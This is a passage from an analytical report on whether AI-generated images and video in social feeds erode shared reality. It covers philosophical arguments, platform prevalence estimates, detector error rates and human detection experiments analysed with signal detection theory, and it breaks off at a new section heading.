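# Synthetic media in social feeds and shared reality: does it change what people believe?

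## What shared reality means and how its erosion could be measured

Synthetic media are images, video or audio that AI has generated or substantially altered. They now appear alongside ordinary recordings in social feeds, often about the same events, and psychologists, political scientists and philosophers have begun to ask how this mixture affects belief and trust. During the Iran war of 2026, for example, one piece of fabricated footage had passed 12 million views by the time a crowd-sourced verification system debunked it, according to Arab News' *War images and video footage created by AI erode trust*. Rumours also spread that an Iranian strike had killed or injured Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and Israel answered with three videos of him, one of them in a coffee shop. The footage was genuine, but a trick of the light made viewers think they saw a sixth finger on his hand,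 a familiar flaw of AI-generated images. One post on X pointing to the supposed finger drew nearly five million views.

Neither figure measures how many people changed their minds, since people can view something without believing it. But the two halves of the story point in opposite directions, and both bear on what writers on the subject call shared reality: the facts that people in a society accept in common, and know that others accept, because they trust overlapping evidence. Shared reality requires common evidence as well as agreement. If half a town believes that the bridge is down because they saw pictures of it, and the other half because a fortune-teller told them, they agree about the bridge but have no common way to settle their next dispute. Shared reality also requires people to know that others agree. A voter who accepts an election count but thinks her neighbours reject it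 will act differently from one who knows that they accept it too.

### Why recordings mattered

In 2018 the journalist Franklin Foer called video "our strongest remaining tether to the idea of common reality". Habgood-Coote (2023) quotes this line in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* and asks why video should matter more than any other source of knowledge. The philosopher Regina Rini had already given the most developed answer.

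Most of what people know about public events comes from testimony, meaning what others tell them. Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, starts from the norms that make it reasonable to rely on testimony. People who tell others something imply that they are sincere and know what they are talking about, and those who regularly fail on either count lose their reputation. Recordings act as a backstop for these norms. Sometimes a recording directly corrects testimony, which Rini calls acute correction. For example, Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known of the Watergate cover-up, and his aides repeated the denial. Then a tape from June 1972 came out of him ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry, and he resigned within weeks.

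More often no tape ever appears, and the mere chance of one keeps people careful. Rini calls this passive regulation and thinks it the more important effect. Her example is the dismissal of the FBI director James Comey in 2017. Donald Trump hinted that he had "tapes" of their conversations, then admitted that he had none. Many observers took the episode as support for Comey, since a man who knew the Nixon precedent, and who might have been on tape himself, had a strong reason to tell the truth. (She limits the claim to public events. Few people expect a microphone in their own kitchen.)

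A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a person saying or doing something they did not say or do. Rini's chief fear is that public figures will dismiss real recordings as fake and nobody will be able to establish the truth. This worries her more than people believing deepfakes. The benefit to public figures of being able to dismiss real recordings is known as the liar's dividend, and Rini calls such an unresolved dispute a backstop crisis. After enough of these crises, she argues, people will stop treating a recording as something close to seeing the event themselves and will treat it like a painting, which is only as reliable as the person who made it. Recordings would then be another form of testimony and could no longer serve as an independent check on what people say. Speakers, knowing this, would have less reason to be honest. An experiment on viewers cannot test this last step directly,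 because it concerns how speakers behave.

One objection to Rini's argument is that Stalin's retouchers were removing comrades who had fallen from favour from photographs long before Photoshop, and people have known for decades that photographs can deceive, yet no collapse followed. Rini replies that video grips people more than stills do, and that machine learning lets forgers produce fakes quickly, in bulk and to order. In her best reply, she suggests that people kept trusting photographs after Photoshop partly because they could check them against video, whereas nothing comparable exists for checking video. For example, when an odd photograph of Joe Biden apparently biting his wife's finger circulated in late 2019, a journalist went looking for the video.

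Fallis (2020), in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, argues more modestly and more exactly that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry to viewers. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, sets out the analogy the argument relies on. A coral snake's colouring signals venom, but some harmless king snakes have nearly the same colouring. Where they are common, the colouring is weaker evidence of venom, even when the snake is a coral snake. The strength of a signal as evidence depends on how much more likely it is to appear when what it indicates is true than when it is false.

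As a hypothetical example, suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a politician used a slur at a rally. A convincing video of it would surface 50% of the time if he did, but only 0.5% of the time if he did not, because forgery is expensive. The video is then 100 times likelier if he used the slur, so seeing it should raise her estimate from 10% to about 92%. If cheap tools raise the chance of a convincing forgery from 0.5% to 5%, the ratio falls to 10, and the same video should raise her estimate to only about 53%. The video is now weaker evidence, even if it is genuine and nobody has deceived her.

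Harris argues that the damage from synthetic media depends on how likely it is that relevant and convincing fakes exist in a given environment. Counting only existing fakes would miss the case in which a politician's opponents were about to forge a clip when a real one with the same content appeared. The mere ability to make fakes isn't enough to cause the damage, since anyone can lie and people still learn from one another. Harris's account explains why synthetic media weakens footage of a politician uttering a slur, as evidence, more than footage of the same politician uttering a platitude, which hardly anyone would bother to forge.

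### The objection that trust always rested on sources

Rini's argument, though not Fallis's, depends on video having once been evidence that people could accept without relying on others. Habgood-Coote denies that it ever was. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, calibrated and maintained it, even if she can't name them. In the same way, he argues, someone who believes a news photograph relies on a practice in which photographers, editors and publishers follow norms and punish those who break them. If so, deepfakes add violations to a practice that already had many, and they weaken video as evidence to some degree without changing what kind of evidence it is.

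Much of the history of photography supports Habgood-Coote. There was never a period when people could trust a picture simply because a camera had made it. In 1869, after the trial of a photographer who sold pictures of ghosts, the *New York World* asked who could trust a photograph from then on. Film-makers used toy boats to produce naval battles from the Spanish-American War of 1898, and that same year the editor of a photography magazine remarked that everybody faked. Habgood-Coote, drawing on the historian Andie Tucher, says the situation improved because news photographers built a professional identity around reproducing facts and turned "faker" into an insult.

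Keith Raymond Harris (2021), in *Video on demand*, observes that an audience may dismiss even the most realistic video when it comes from a dubious source, and accept a poor one from a source it trusts. In a later essay, *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, Harris adds that forgers never needed AI because they could slow a clip down, hire a lookalike or attach a false caption, so viewers have always had to consider where footage came from.

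The critics have the stronger historical argument, but shared reality is less secure on their account than it may seem, because belief in a recording then depends on trust in its source, and people do not all trust the same sources. Harris concedes that the first Moon landing became common knowledge because widely trusted broadcasters showed it, and that those who distrusted the broadcasters concluded that a film studio had made the footage. Researchers can test the two views. If Rini is right, doubt should spread to recordings in general, whoever publishes them. If her critics are right, people should trust clips from strangers less but keep believing the outlets they believed before.

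### Five claims

Talk of "eroding" shared reality runs together at least five claims:

1. People mistake fakes for real recordings.
2. Fakes change what people believe.
3. People doubt genuine recordings.
4. Distrust spreads to news organisations.
5. Groups diverge on what happened.

Each can hold without the others. Suppose a dam fails above a town. One resident believes an AI-generated clip of water pouring down the main street is real, but her beliefs about the flood don't change because she had already read an accurate report. Her brother sees a crude deepfake of the dam's engineer laughing at the victims, and thinks worse of the engineer even though he knows at once that it is fake. A neighbour has seen no fakes, but has heard so much about them that he dismisses a real phone video of the breach, while still believing the written account in the local paper. A teacher judges every clip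 correctly, but stops believing the regional broadcaster on any subject after learning that it aired a synthetic clip. She still trusts her friends' phone videos. Finally, people upstream and people downstream may disagree about whether the operator ignored warnings because they have watched different footage, even though all of it is genuine and everyone trusts the paper they read.

Forgers have counted on cases like the brother's, though his may look the least likely of these. Rini reproduces a Reddit user's 2018 request for a fake sex video of the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov. The user expected the video to ruin Kadyrov even though everyone would know it was fake. Harris likewise argues that a video can leave viewers with damaging associations that never amount to belief.

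The list omits one loss that concerns philosophers. Harris distinguishes fakes that produce false beliefs, fakes that make people withhold belief, and fakes that remove a belief's warrant, by which he means whatever turns a true belief into knowledge. A viewer can correctly believe a genuine clip and still not know that what it shows is true, because she could so easily have seen a fake instead. Her state of mind need not change when this happens, so no questionnaire could detect it, and the evidence from experiments and surveys neither supports nor undermines the claim.

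### Origin and truth

Whether AI made a clip is a separate question from whether the claim that comes with it is true, as the floods in Nepal on 26 August 2026 show. *How To Tell If A Disaster Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake* (Borkotoky, 2026) puts the death toll at 616 or more. The debris reached the valley floor at about half past eight in the morning, and the first misattributed video was online by lunchtime. A day after the disaster, *Fake flood footage inundates social media after Nepal disaster*, a fact-check by Nicholas for the Australian news agency AAP, found Facebook users passing off AI-generated images and authentic clips of floods in other countries as pictures of Nepal. Perfect AI detection would have caught the generated images but not the misattributed clips.

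It is just as easy to make the opposite error and reject a true report because the image attached to it is fake. Suppose someone posts an AI-generated picture of flooded houses above a correct report of the flood's death toll. A reader who identifies the picture as synthetic is right, but would be seriously mistaken to conclude that the flood did not happen. Similarly, the German broadcaster DW identified two TikTok videos of US immigration agents as AI-generated, one set in a university classroom and the other at a high-school soccer match. That finding discredits the two videos but does not show what immigration agents did anywhere else.

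Some clips mix real and AI-generated footage. 404 Media's *Real Footage Combined With AI Slop About DC* describes examples among TikTok videos about the National Guard's deployment in Washington. ("AI slop" is low-effort AI-generated content that people make in bulk to attract views, often with no political aim.) The deployment was real, and so was part of each mixed video, so a viewer asked to label one "real" or "AI" would have had no correct answer.

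Researchers use "discernment" for both the ability to tell synthetic media from recorded media and the ability to tell false claims from true ones, and a result about one does not carry over to the other. For example, training people to spot AI-generated hands would not help them recognize real footage of an old flood that has been captioned as a recent one.

### Suspicion and discernment

If people catch more fakes after a media campaign, they may have become better at telling fake from real, or they may just be calling more content fake, whether or not it is. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate these two explanations.

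In signal detection theory, every clip gives the viewer some impression of fakeness. Synthetic clips give a stronger impression on average, but the impressions from real and synthetic clips overlap. The viewer answers "AI-generated" whenever the impression exceeds her threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how far apart the average impressions from the two kinds of clip are for that viewer. The response criterion, c, measures where she sets the threshold. Both are calculated from the hit rate H, the share of synthetic clips she calls AI-generated, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of real clips she calls AI-generated.

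d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the centre of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 30% becomes −0.52. A d′ of 0 means viewers do no better than guessing. When synthetic clips are treated as the signal, as in *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a negative c means a lean towards answering "AI-generated" and a positive c means a lean towards "real".

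Take a viewer who flags 70% of fakes and 30% of real clips. Her d′ is 0.52 + 0.52, or about 1.05, and her c is 0. Then comes a scare about deepfakes, and she flags 85% of fakes and 50% of real clips:

| | Fakes flagged | Real clips flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scare | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |
| After the scare | 85% | 50% | 1.04 | −0.52 |

She has become more suspicious but no better at telling real clips from fakes. The same shift in where she draws the line would look like an impressive gain, from 70% to 85%, in a study that reported only the fakes, and like a collapse of trust in a study that reported only the real clips.

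How much the shift lowers her accuracy depends on the share of clips in her feed that are fake. If half are fake, as in many experiments, her overall accuracy falls only slightly, from 70% to 67.5%. If one in ten is fake, it falls from 70% to 53.5%, because most of the clips she now rejects are real. Even before the scare, she would have called 34% of the clips in such a feed AI-generated when only 10% were. This is an AI attribution bias, a tendency to call items AI-generated more often than they are, and it can occur even when c is exactly 0 if fakes are rare.

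The value of z is infinite at 0% or 100%, which is a problem in short tests because some people catch every fake. Xue and colleagues showed each participant nine AI-generated videos. To keep z finite, they used a standard correction that adds half a hit to the count and one clip to the total, so nine out of nine becomes 9.5 out of 10, or 95%.

### What the kinds of study can show

In a forced-exposure experiment, researchers show participants selected items that they might never have seen in their own feeds. In a typical example, Xue and colleagues had 973 US adults watch 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them AI-generated, and say for each whether AI or a human had made it, how sure they were and how likely they were to share it. Because researchers control what everyone sees, this design can measure sensitivity and criterion cleanly. If they assign different material at random,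 it can also show that a particular item caused a particular change. It cannot show how often people encounter such items in their feeds, or what they notice when nobody has told them to look for AI.

To isolate the effect of the deepfake format, an experiment needs to compare a deepfake with the same sort of falsehood in another form, such as text, as well as with a control. Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025), in *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, screened 2,004 papers from five databases and found 22 that studied the effects of deepfakes on beliefs, memories or behaviour. Many of the experiments lacked this comparison. If a written lie would have lowered opinion of a politician as much as a deepfake did, the experiment has measured the effect of lying rather than of the format. Most of the studies that Ching and colleagues tabulate also measured effects straight after exposure, so they don't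 show whether any effect remained a week later.

Field experiments randomly assign people to a change in their ordinary lives, such as a different feed or a warning from a newspaper they already read, and then track what those people do. They come closest to answering the question most people care about. But they are expensive, often need the help of a platform or publisher, and can miss a real effect if participants see few fakes during the study.

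Surveys reach large, representative samples and can track trust over years, but they rely on self-reports, and a person may report seeing many fakes because they already distrusted what they saw. Platform audits, in which researchers collect and classify posts, show how much synthetic material circulates and how many views it gets, but not how viewers interpreted it.

No single study design covers all five claims. Divergence between groups is especially hard to establish, because researchers must ask both groups the same factual questions more than once and separate the effect of synthetic media from everything else that drives the groups apart. Since shared reality includes knowing what others accept, a full measurement would also ask each group what it thinks the other believes.

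## How much synthetic media people see in their feeds

Researchers, companies and fact-checkers have tried to estimate how much synthetic media people see. Their figures range from 2% or 3% of Instagram search results to 59% of the videos shown to a new TikTok account. Much of this variation comes from what they measured, which can be the synthetic share of uploads, of items a platform recommends, of views, or of known falsehoods.

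Suppose users of a small video platform upload 1,000 videos in a day, 300 of them made by AI. The platform recommends 100 of the videos, including 20 synthetic ones. The videos draw a million views in total, 100,000 of them for synthetic videos. Fact-checkers find ten misleading videos, four of them synthetic. Synthetic videos then account for 30% of uploads, 20% of recommended videos, 10% of views and 40% of videos found to be misleading. All four figures are correct, and nobody could work out one from another without the platform's records.

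*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of social media platforms' policies, found that platforms use terms such as "AI-generated", "AI-assisted" and "deepfake" without clear or consistent definitions. The art-sharing site Pixiv counts a work as AI-generated only if AI carried out all or most of the production. TikTok's definition also covers images, video and audio that AI has only modified (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, 2025). A photo edited with an AI tool to remove a lamp post could therefore fall under TikTok's definition but not Pixiv's.

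### Uploads

*Measured from the feed* (Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues, 2026), a study of the environmental footprint of AI video, estimates the number of AI videos generated in 2026 at 6.2 to 9.5 billion. The researchers crawled the public feed of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, for 54 days and collected 3.3 million videos, or about 22 million a year. They also monitored a public counter on the website of HeyGen, another generator, and used totals disclosed by six other providers. More than half of the 6.2 billion comes from a single provider, Grok Imagine. Nobody knows how many of the generated videos people posted. HeyGen's counter includes private videos, and a user may make ten versions of a clip and post one.

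The nearest thing to an academic estimate of the synthetic share of uploads comes from the platform X. *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to check about 2.5 million images from posts about the US presidential election from July to September 2024. The model classified about 90% of the images and labeled 12% of those as AI-generated. A separate detector put the share for text at 1.4%. Ten percent of the users who shared AI-generated images accounted for 80% of such images.

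The 12% figure depends heavily on how often GPT-4o was wrong. It scored 0.96 on 2,400 test images of known origin using F1, which combines the share of AI-generated images it flagged with the share of its flags that were correct. A detector that mislabeled 4% of real images and 4% of AI-generated ones would get that score. On election posts, where most images are real, such a detector would label 12% of images as AI-generated when the true share was about 9%.

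Detectors also do worse on images that circulate on X than on tidy test sets. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, tested six detectors on about 21,700 images from the platform. GPT-5-mini, a more recent OpenAI model, caught 55% of the AI-generated images and wrongly flagged 15% of the authentic ones. At that false-alarm rate, a detector would flag 15% of the images on a platform that had no synthetic ones. The two studies used different models and images, so this result cannot be used to correct the 12% estimate, but it is a good reason to treat that estimate as rough. Trends are even harder to measure. RINE, a specialised detector, caught 75% of the AI-generated images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025, so a researcher who kept using it would miss a larger share of synthetic images over time.

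Companies that sell detectors also publish estimates. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reported that GPTZero's detection tool had flagged over 18% of the 43 million social media posts it had scanned since mid-July, and 42% of those on LinkedIn. These posts may not be representative of what people post in general, and GPTZero gains customers when people worry about AI content.

### Recommended items

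The 59% figure comes from Kapwing, a company that sells video-editing tools. For *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, Kapwing's staff opened a new TikTok account, scrolled through the first 500 videos on the main feed and classified 294 of them as "AI slop". They separately coded 10,742 videos from TikTok's pages for popular hashtags. Constantin (2026) rightly keeps the two samples separate in *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop*. On the hashtag pages, the AI slop share was 57% for children's videos, about a third for health, history, and science and education, and under 2% for fitness, music and fashion.

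The 59% figure is not a reliable estimate of what TikTok users see, because it describes one account. TikTok chooses each video partly based on how the user responded to earlier ones, so 500 videos from one feed are much weaker evidence than one video from each of 500 feeds. New accounts are also unusual, because TikTok shows them broadly popular videos until it has enough data on the user's tastes. Kapwing's category also includes any video with obviously AI-generated visuals, even carefully made ones that few people would call slop, but excludes AI footage good enough to pass as real.

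Kapwing found that 104 (21%) of the first 500 videos on a new YouTube Shorts account were AI-generated, so it describes TikTok's rate as nearly three times YouTube's. But Net Influencer dates the YouTube research to October 2025, while the TikTok data run to May 2026. AI video was spreading quickly in those months, which may explain part of the gap.

Stanusch and colleagues, who work for the research group AI Forensics, sampled search results instead of feeds. There is no standard feed to sample, because people see more AI videos if they linger on them and fewer if they skip them. In June 2025, the researchers used new accounts in Spain, Germany and Poland to search TikTok and Instagram for 13 hashtags, such as #health, #history and #trump, and examined the top 30 results for each search. Two people independently coded every item without seeing its caption or any AI label.

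On TikTok, the researchers classed 183 of 720 results as synthetic in the first round and 161 of 690 ten days later, about a quarter each time. Around three in ten of these synthetic posts also contained ordinary footage or photographs. The share on Instagram was far lower, at about 5% in the study's text and 2% to 3% in its breakdown by country. Search results, like Kapwing's hashtag pages, show what a platform offers people who look for a subject, which may differ a good deal from what appears in their feeds unasked. The researchers also chose some hashtags because AI images on those subjects had already gone viral, which probably raised the share.

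### Views

Most evidence on views comes from counts for particular accounts. 404 Media reported that Alexios Mantzarlis, who writes the newsletter *Faked Up*, counted 400 TikTok videos with AI-generated voices of Donald Trump and Elon Musk making vaguely motivational remarks. The videos came from about two dozen accounts and had more than 700 million views, an average of about 1.75 million per video.

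The British fact-checking charity Full Fact made a similar count for fake announcements of government policy, including a 48-hour limit on parking outside one's own home. Four Facebook pages and four TikTok accounts had drawn more than 8.4 million views and at least 163,000 shares, according to GB News' *King Charles falsely shown discussing ‘political instability’ in AI fake videos*. Full Fact thought this engagement suggested that many users believed the videos were genuine. Some surely did, but people also share videos they find absurd, and view counts can include one-second views and repeat views by the same person.

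Such tallies show that individual synthetic videos can reach very large audiences. They cannot be converted into a share of what people watch without the total number of views over the same period, which TikTok and Facebook would have to supply.

### Known falsehoods

Chrysidis and colleagues also built a collection of visual falsehoods from Community Notes, the system through which volunteers on X write corrections to misleading posts. It contains more than 150,000 pairs of notes and posts with images or video, up to January 2026. The researchers sorted the posts using a language model and keyword searches. When they checked 600 by hand, they agreed with 87% to 95% of the labels, depending on the category.

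| | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Real, with a misleading caption or context | 60.2% | 75.6% |
| Edited | 23.3% | 9.3% |
| AI-generated | 16.3% | 12.8% |

Misused real recordings were therefore several times as common as AI-generated ones. But the number of AI-generated items rose steadily, and fastest for video towards the end, so an average over several years probably understates the recent share. The collection also includes notes that other volunteers never endorsed, so some of its "known falsehoods" are only accusations. Earlier research found that only about 11.5% of proposed notes win enough agreement for X to publish them. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) used only notes that raters had found helpful, which left 82,076 posts from two years.

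AI-generated falsehoods drew more than their share of attention. Chrysidis and colleagues called a post viral if its likes, reposts and replies put it in the top 1% for its month and medium. On average, the AI-generated share of viral posts was 1.56 times the AI-generated share of all posts in the collection for images, and 1.25 times for videos. In a month when AI had made 16% of the images in the collection, the image ratio would mean it had made about 25% of the viral ones. This may partly reflect how volunteers find posts. They took longer to write a first note on AI-generated items, and if they tend to notice such fakes only after they have spread, the obscure ones will be missing from the data.

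The fact-checking organisation Full Fact suspected AI in 4 of its fact checks in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025. It published over 750 fact checks and related pieces in 2025, according to its *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025). By October 2026, AI-generated falsehoods made up nearly a quarter of everything it checked, Joseph O'Leary wrote in Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026). A rise this steep almost certainly reflects a real increase in fakes, but these figures cover only what one organisation chose to check, and it may choose more AI cases if it becomes more worried about AI.

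The best available evidence on how many of these fakes did harm covers only their potential for harm. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, a joint study with the University of Westminster, assessed 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation from January 2025 to March 2026, including false statements by chatbots as well as images, audio and video. The researchers judged that 94 gave a substantially false picture and the other 18 were only narrowly inaccurate. Using a model of how false information leads to consequences such as violence, financial loss or damage to health, they rated 46 items (41%) as having substantive potential to cause or contribute to harm and 66 (59%) as having little or none.

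The researchers did not trace what happened to people who saw the items, so the 41% is not the share of items that hurt someone. They also did not draw the 112 items at random from all AI-generated falsehoods in Britain. Still, the result suggests that even among fakes that drew researchers' attention, most were unlikely to do much damage individually.

### Entertainment, bait and false claims about events

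Much of the synthetic material in feeds makes no serious claim about the world. Under #trump and #zelensky, Stanusch and colleagues found mostly mockery, such as politicians shown as toddlers. Under #history they found imagined first-person views of past events, and under #health, animations of the inside of the body. They identified two items under #trump as plausible disinformation and could not determine the origin of six videos under #zelensky.

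More than 80% of the synthetic items they found were photorealistic, but an image can look like a photograph and still show something nobody would believe. The communication researcher Cuihua Shen and her co-authors studied more than 28,000 AI-generated images from Instagram that combined realism and unreality in this way. According to UC Davis, where Shen works, the researchers found that even the most photorealistic images departed from reality in the subject's physical features, its behaviour or the setting. An extreme case is "Shrimp Jesus", a widely shared series of images that merged Christ with a crustacean.

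Technical mistakes are a much poorer clue. Peng, Qian and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Synthetic Realities*, examined 4,335 AI-generated images from Instagram and X and found that production flaws were rare and that few images showed clear signs of AI. Viewers can recognise Shrimp Jesus as synthetic because they know the subject is impossible, but they can't use that clue for a synthetic picture of an ordinary flooded street. Both studies also had to start from images that researchers could already identify as AI-generated. Such collections probably leave out images whose makers hid their use of AI well, so the images in them may be stranger than synthetic images in general.

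Much of the strangeness has a commercial explanation. Platforms pay creators according to the attention they attract, and AI makes it cheap to post hundreds of variations in the hope that a few become popular. Accounts that specialise in this automated production posted over 80% of the synthetic items that Stanusch and colleagues found on TikTok. Kapwing's *AI Slop Report* identified AI slop channels among the 100 top trending YouTube channels in each country and took revenue estimates from Social Blade, a site that tracks channel statistics. The Decoder reported that the ten highest earners make an estimated $33.6 million a year in total, led by an Indian channel about an animated monkey. YouTube has not confirmed those sums. The journalist Max Read says that most producers live in middle-income countries such as India, Kenya and Ukraine, where a successful channel can pay more than the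 median wage.

Producers who are paid for attention have no particular reason to care whether a video is true, and wars and disasters attract a lot of attention. Fabricated footage circulated during the Iran war of 2026, and AI-generated flood pictures appeared within a day of the Nepal disaster that August. A listing in Full Fact's *Culture & Society* records that after attacks on Riyadh airport, people shared AI-generated footage of the scene together with an old video of Dubai airport. In both Riyadh and Nepal, the synthetic media served the same purpose as real footage with a false caption.

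A video can also move from one category to the other. In 2025 a YouTube channel that specialised in AI-generated explosions posted a clip of what looked like a nuclear blast and disclosed that it was synthetic. Others copied the clip to TikTok and presented it as real footage from Iran. Stanusch and colleagues found it there among the top results for #trump. Both postings would be included in a count of synthetic videos, though only the TikTok version made a false claim about an event.

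### What people say they have seen

Surveys avoid the problem of sampling feeds by asking people what they have seen. The British think tank Demos found that 30% of UK voters reported seeing AI-generated content about candidates. In the same polling, 42% said they were worried that fake videos or deepfakes of politicians would affect the local and devolved elections of 7 May 2026, and 23% said they were not (Cooke, 2026, in *The Independent*).

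People can report only the AI content they recognised, so they leave out the fakes that fooled them, which matter most for the claim that people mistake fakes for real recordings. They may also count genuine clips that they wrongly took for AI, or fakes that they saw only in a news item debunking them. The first error lowers the reported figure and the second raises it, and nobody knows which is larger. Only 3% of UK adults in a March 2026 YouGov poll, reported by Full Fact (2026), said they found it very easy to tell whether a video was genuine or AI-generated. The 30% also combines people who saw one obvious joke about a candidate with people who saw a convincing deepfake every day.

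### What outsiders cannot measure

Researchers outside the platforms can count posts, search for hashtags and open test accounts. They cannot observe what share of the items real users see is synthetic, how long people watch those items, or how the items are spread across users. If 10% of items were synthetic on average, everyone could be seeing a few each day, or a tenth of users could be seeing almost nothing else, and these would affect shared reality very differently. Outside researchers also cannot tell whether the people who saw a fake later saw the correction. Full Fact has asked the British government to use the Data (Use and Access) Act to give independent researchers, including accredited fact-checkers, secure access to platform data.

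Access to platforms' records would show how many people watched a clip of an airport on fire, for example, but not always whether the clip was AI-generated, because the platforms themselves don't always know. TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025, according to Kapwing, but platforms leave much AI content unlabelled and their detectors make mistakes.

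## How well people tell synthetic media from real recordings

In most experiments, people shown unlabelled clips do somewhat better than guessing at telling which ones AI made, though output from newer generators tends to be harder to spot.

In November 2025, Xue and colleagues tested 973 people on real clips and AI-generated ones from OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney. They paired 21 AI-generated clips with real footage on the same topics, and no participant saw both clips from a pair. Participants correctly judged whether a clip was real or AI-generated 62.5% of the time. They were about equally accurate on real clips (63.5%) and AI-generated ones (61.5%), and showed almost no bias toward either answer (mean response criterion c = 0.02). Their mean sensitivity, d′, was 0.66. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, a viewer with that sensitivity who saw a real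 clip and an AI-generated one side by side would pick out the AI-generated one about 68% of the time.

### Comparing results with chance

Earlier studies found lower accuracy on average. Diel and colleagues (2024), in *As good as chance*, combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found average accuracy of 55.5% overall and 57.3% for video. The interval around the overall average runs from 48.9% to 62.1%, so the true figure could be 50% or close to what Xue and colleagues found. These figures therefore don't establish the paper's conclusion that people detect deepfakes at chance level. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, combined 36 studies of still faces and found almost the same average, 56.1%, but concluded that people do beat chance.

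Diel and colleagues also estimated that people detect deepfakes 39% of the time, which they described as worse than chance. But a detection rate for fakes alone can't be compared with 50%, because it also depends on whether people tend to answer "real" or "fake".

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed people silent five-second clips of a person speaking, some real and some from seven recent generators. Viewers recognised 52.6% of the fakes, which the researchers call near chance, and the paper's subtitle is "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore". But viewers were not guessing, because they called only 24% of the real clips fake, less than half the rate for the fakes. The more worrying result is that they did worse on these fakes than on those from two other collections, which mostly alter or animate faces instead of generating whole scenes. Viewers caught 74.5% and 69.8%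 of those fakes, while their accuracy on real clips was about the same. These rates imply a d′ of roughly 1.2 to 1.4 for the face-based fakes and 0.8 for the fully generated ones.

Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips, half of them real. Participants were right about 64% of the real clips and, on average, 57% of the AI-generated ones. The researchers describe a bias towards assuming clips are synthetic, but these averages show a slight bias towards assuming they are real.

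People performed worst in a test that imitated a news feed. In *As Good as a Coin Toss* (Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, 2024), 1,276 people scrolled through images, audio and video one item at a time, with periodic reminders to keep to their usual browsing pace. They correctly identified 64.6% of authentic items but only 38.8% of synthetic ones, for an overall accuracy of 51.2%.

| | Real items judged real | Synthetic items judged synthetic | d′ | c |
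|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shykula and colleagues | 76.0% | 52.6% | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Xue and colleagues | 63.5% | 61.5% | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | 64% | 57% | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Cooke and colleagues | 64.6% | 38.8% | 0.09 | 0.33 |

Xue and colleagues calculated d′ and c for each participant, then averaged each measure across participants. The other values come from applying the formulas to each study's average rates, which usually gives a slightly lower d′.

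Participants in Cooke and colleagues' study could barely tell synthetic media from real recordings, and they leaned towards answering "real". The researchers suspect that browsing conditions explain why people did worse than in most earlier tests of audio and video. That is plausible, but nobody took a slower version of the same test for comparison. The worse results could also come from the choice of items, or from fatigue, since nearly half the participants judged 144 items.

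### Overconfidence

People may also misjudge how well they can tell synthetic media from real recordings. Verasight's *AI-generated video detection inspires confidence in seven-in-ten Americans*, a November 2025 poll of 1,000 US adults, found that 71% were at least somewhat confident that they could recognise AI-generated videos. This doesn't show overconfidence, because someone who is right 62% of the time has grounds for some confidence. To measure overconfidence, researchers have to compare how well people think they do with how well they actually do.

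Xue and colleagues measured three forms of overconfidence. Overestimation means expecting a higher score than one gets. Before the test, participants expected to get 61.9% of the clips right, almost exactly what they achieved. Overplacement means ranking oneself too high relative to other people. When participants ranked themselves among 100 American adults, they chose the 63rd percentile on average, 12.8 points above the 50th, which is the average true position in a group. Overprecision means being surer of particular answers than one's accuracy justifies. Participants' average certainty was 63.7%, only about one point above their accuracy.

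Some of the overplacement may be justified. Participants compared themselves with American adults in general, but the researchers ranked them against one another. People who take online studies for pay may well be better at spotting AI than the average American.

Scores also varied widely between people. The lowest-scoring quarter expected to get 59% right but got 45%, while the highest-scoring quarter expected 64% and got 82%. Xue and colleagues liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which the least able people overrate themselves most. Luck probably explains much of this pattern. With only 18 clips, someone of exactly average ability would get eight or fewer right about one time in eleven, and would then look overconfident even if she had judged her ability well. Chance alone would produce roughly two-thirds of the observed variation in scores.

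Participants who rated their own AI literacy highly did somewhat better on the test, but they also overestimated themselves more on all three measures. In Cooke and colleagues' test, people who said they were highly familiar with synthetic media got 51.9% right, compared with 51.1% for people who said they were unfamiliar with it.

Of the three forms of overconfidence, overprecision (excess certainty) had the most consistent link with willingness to share. Participants rated how likely they would be to send each clip to family or friends on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average rating was 2.4. Those one standard deviation higher in overprecision gave ratings about 0.33 points higher. Overestimation and overplacement had no clear link with sharing once the researchers accounted for all three forms. Overprecision was associated with more willingness to share clips that participants thought were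 real, but less willingness to share clips they thought were AI-generated.

That pattern makes sense if people hesitate to pass on something they aren't sure about. But the correlation could also arise because some people choose high numbers on every scale, including certainty and sharing. Participants also had to judge where each clip came from just before saying whether they would share it, which people scrolling a feed seldom do.

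### What makes a fake easier or harder to spot

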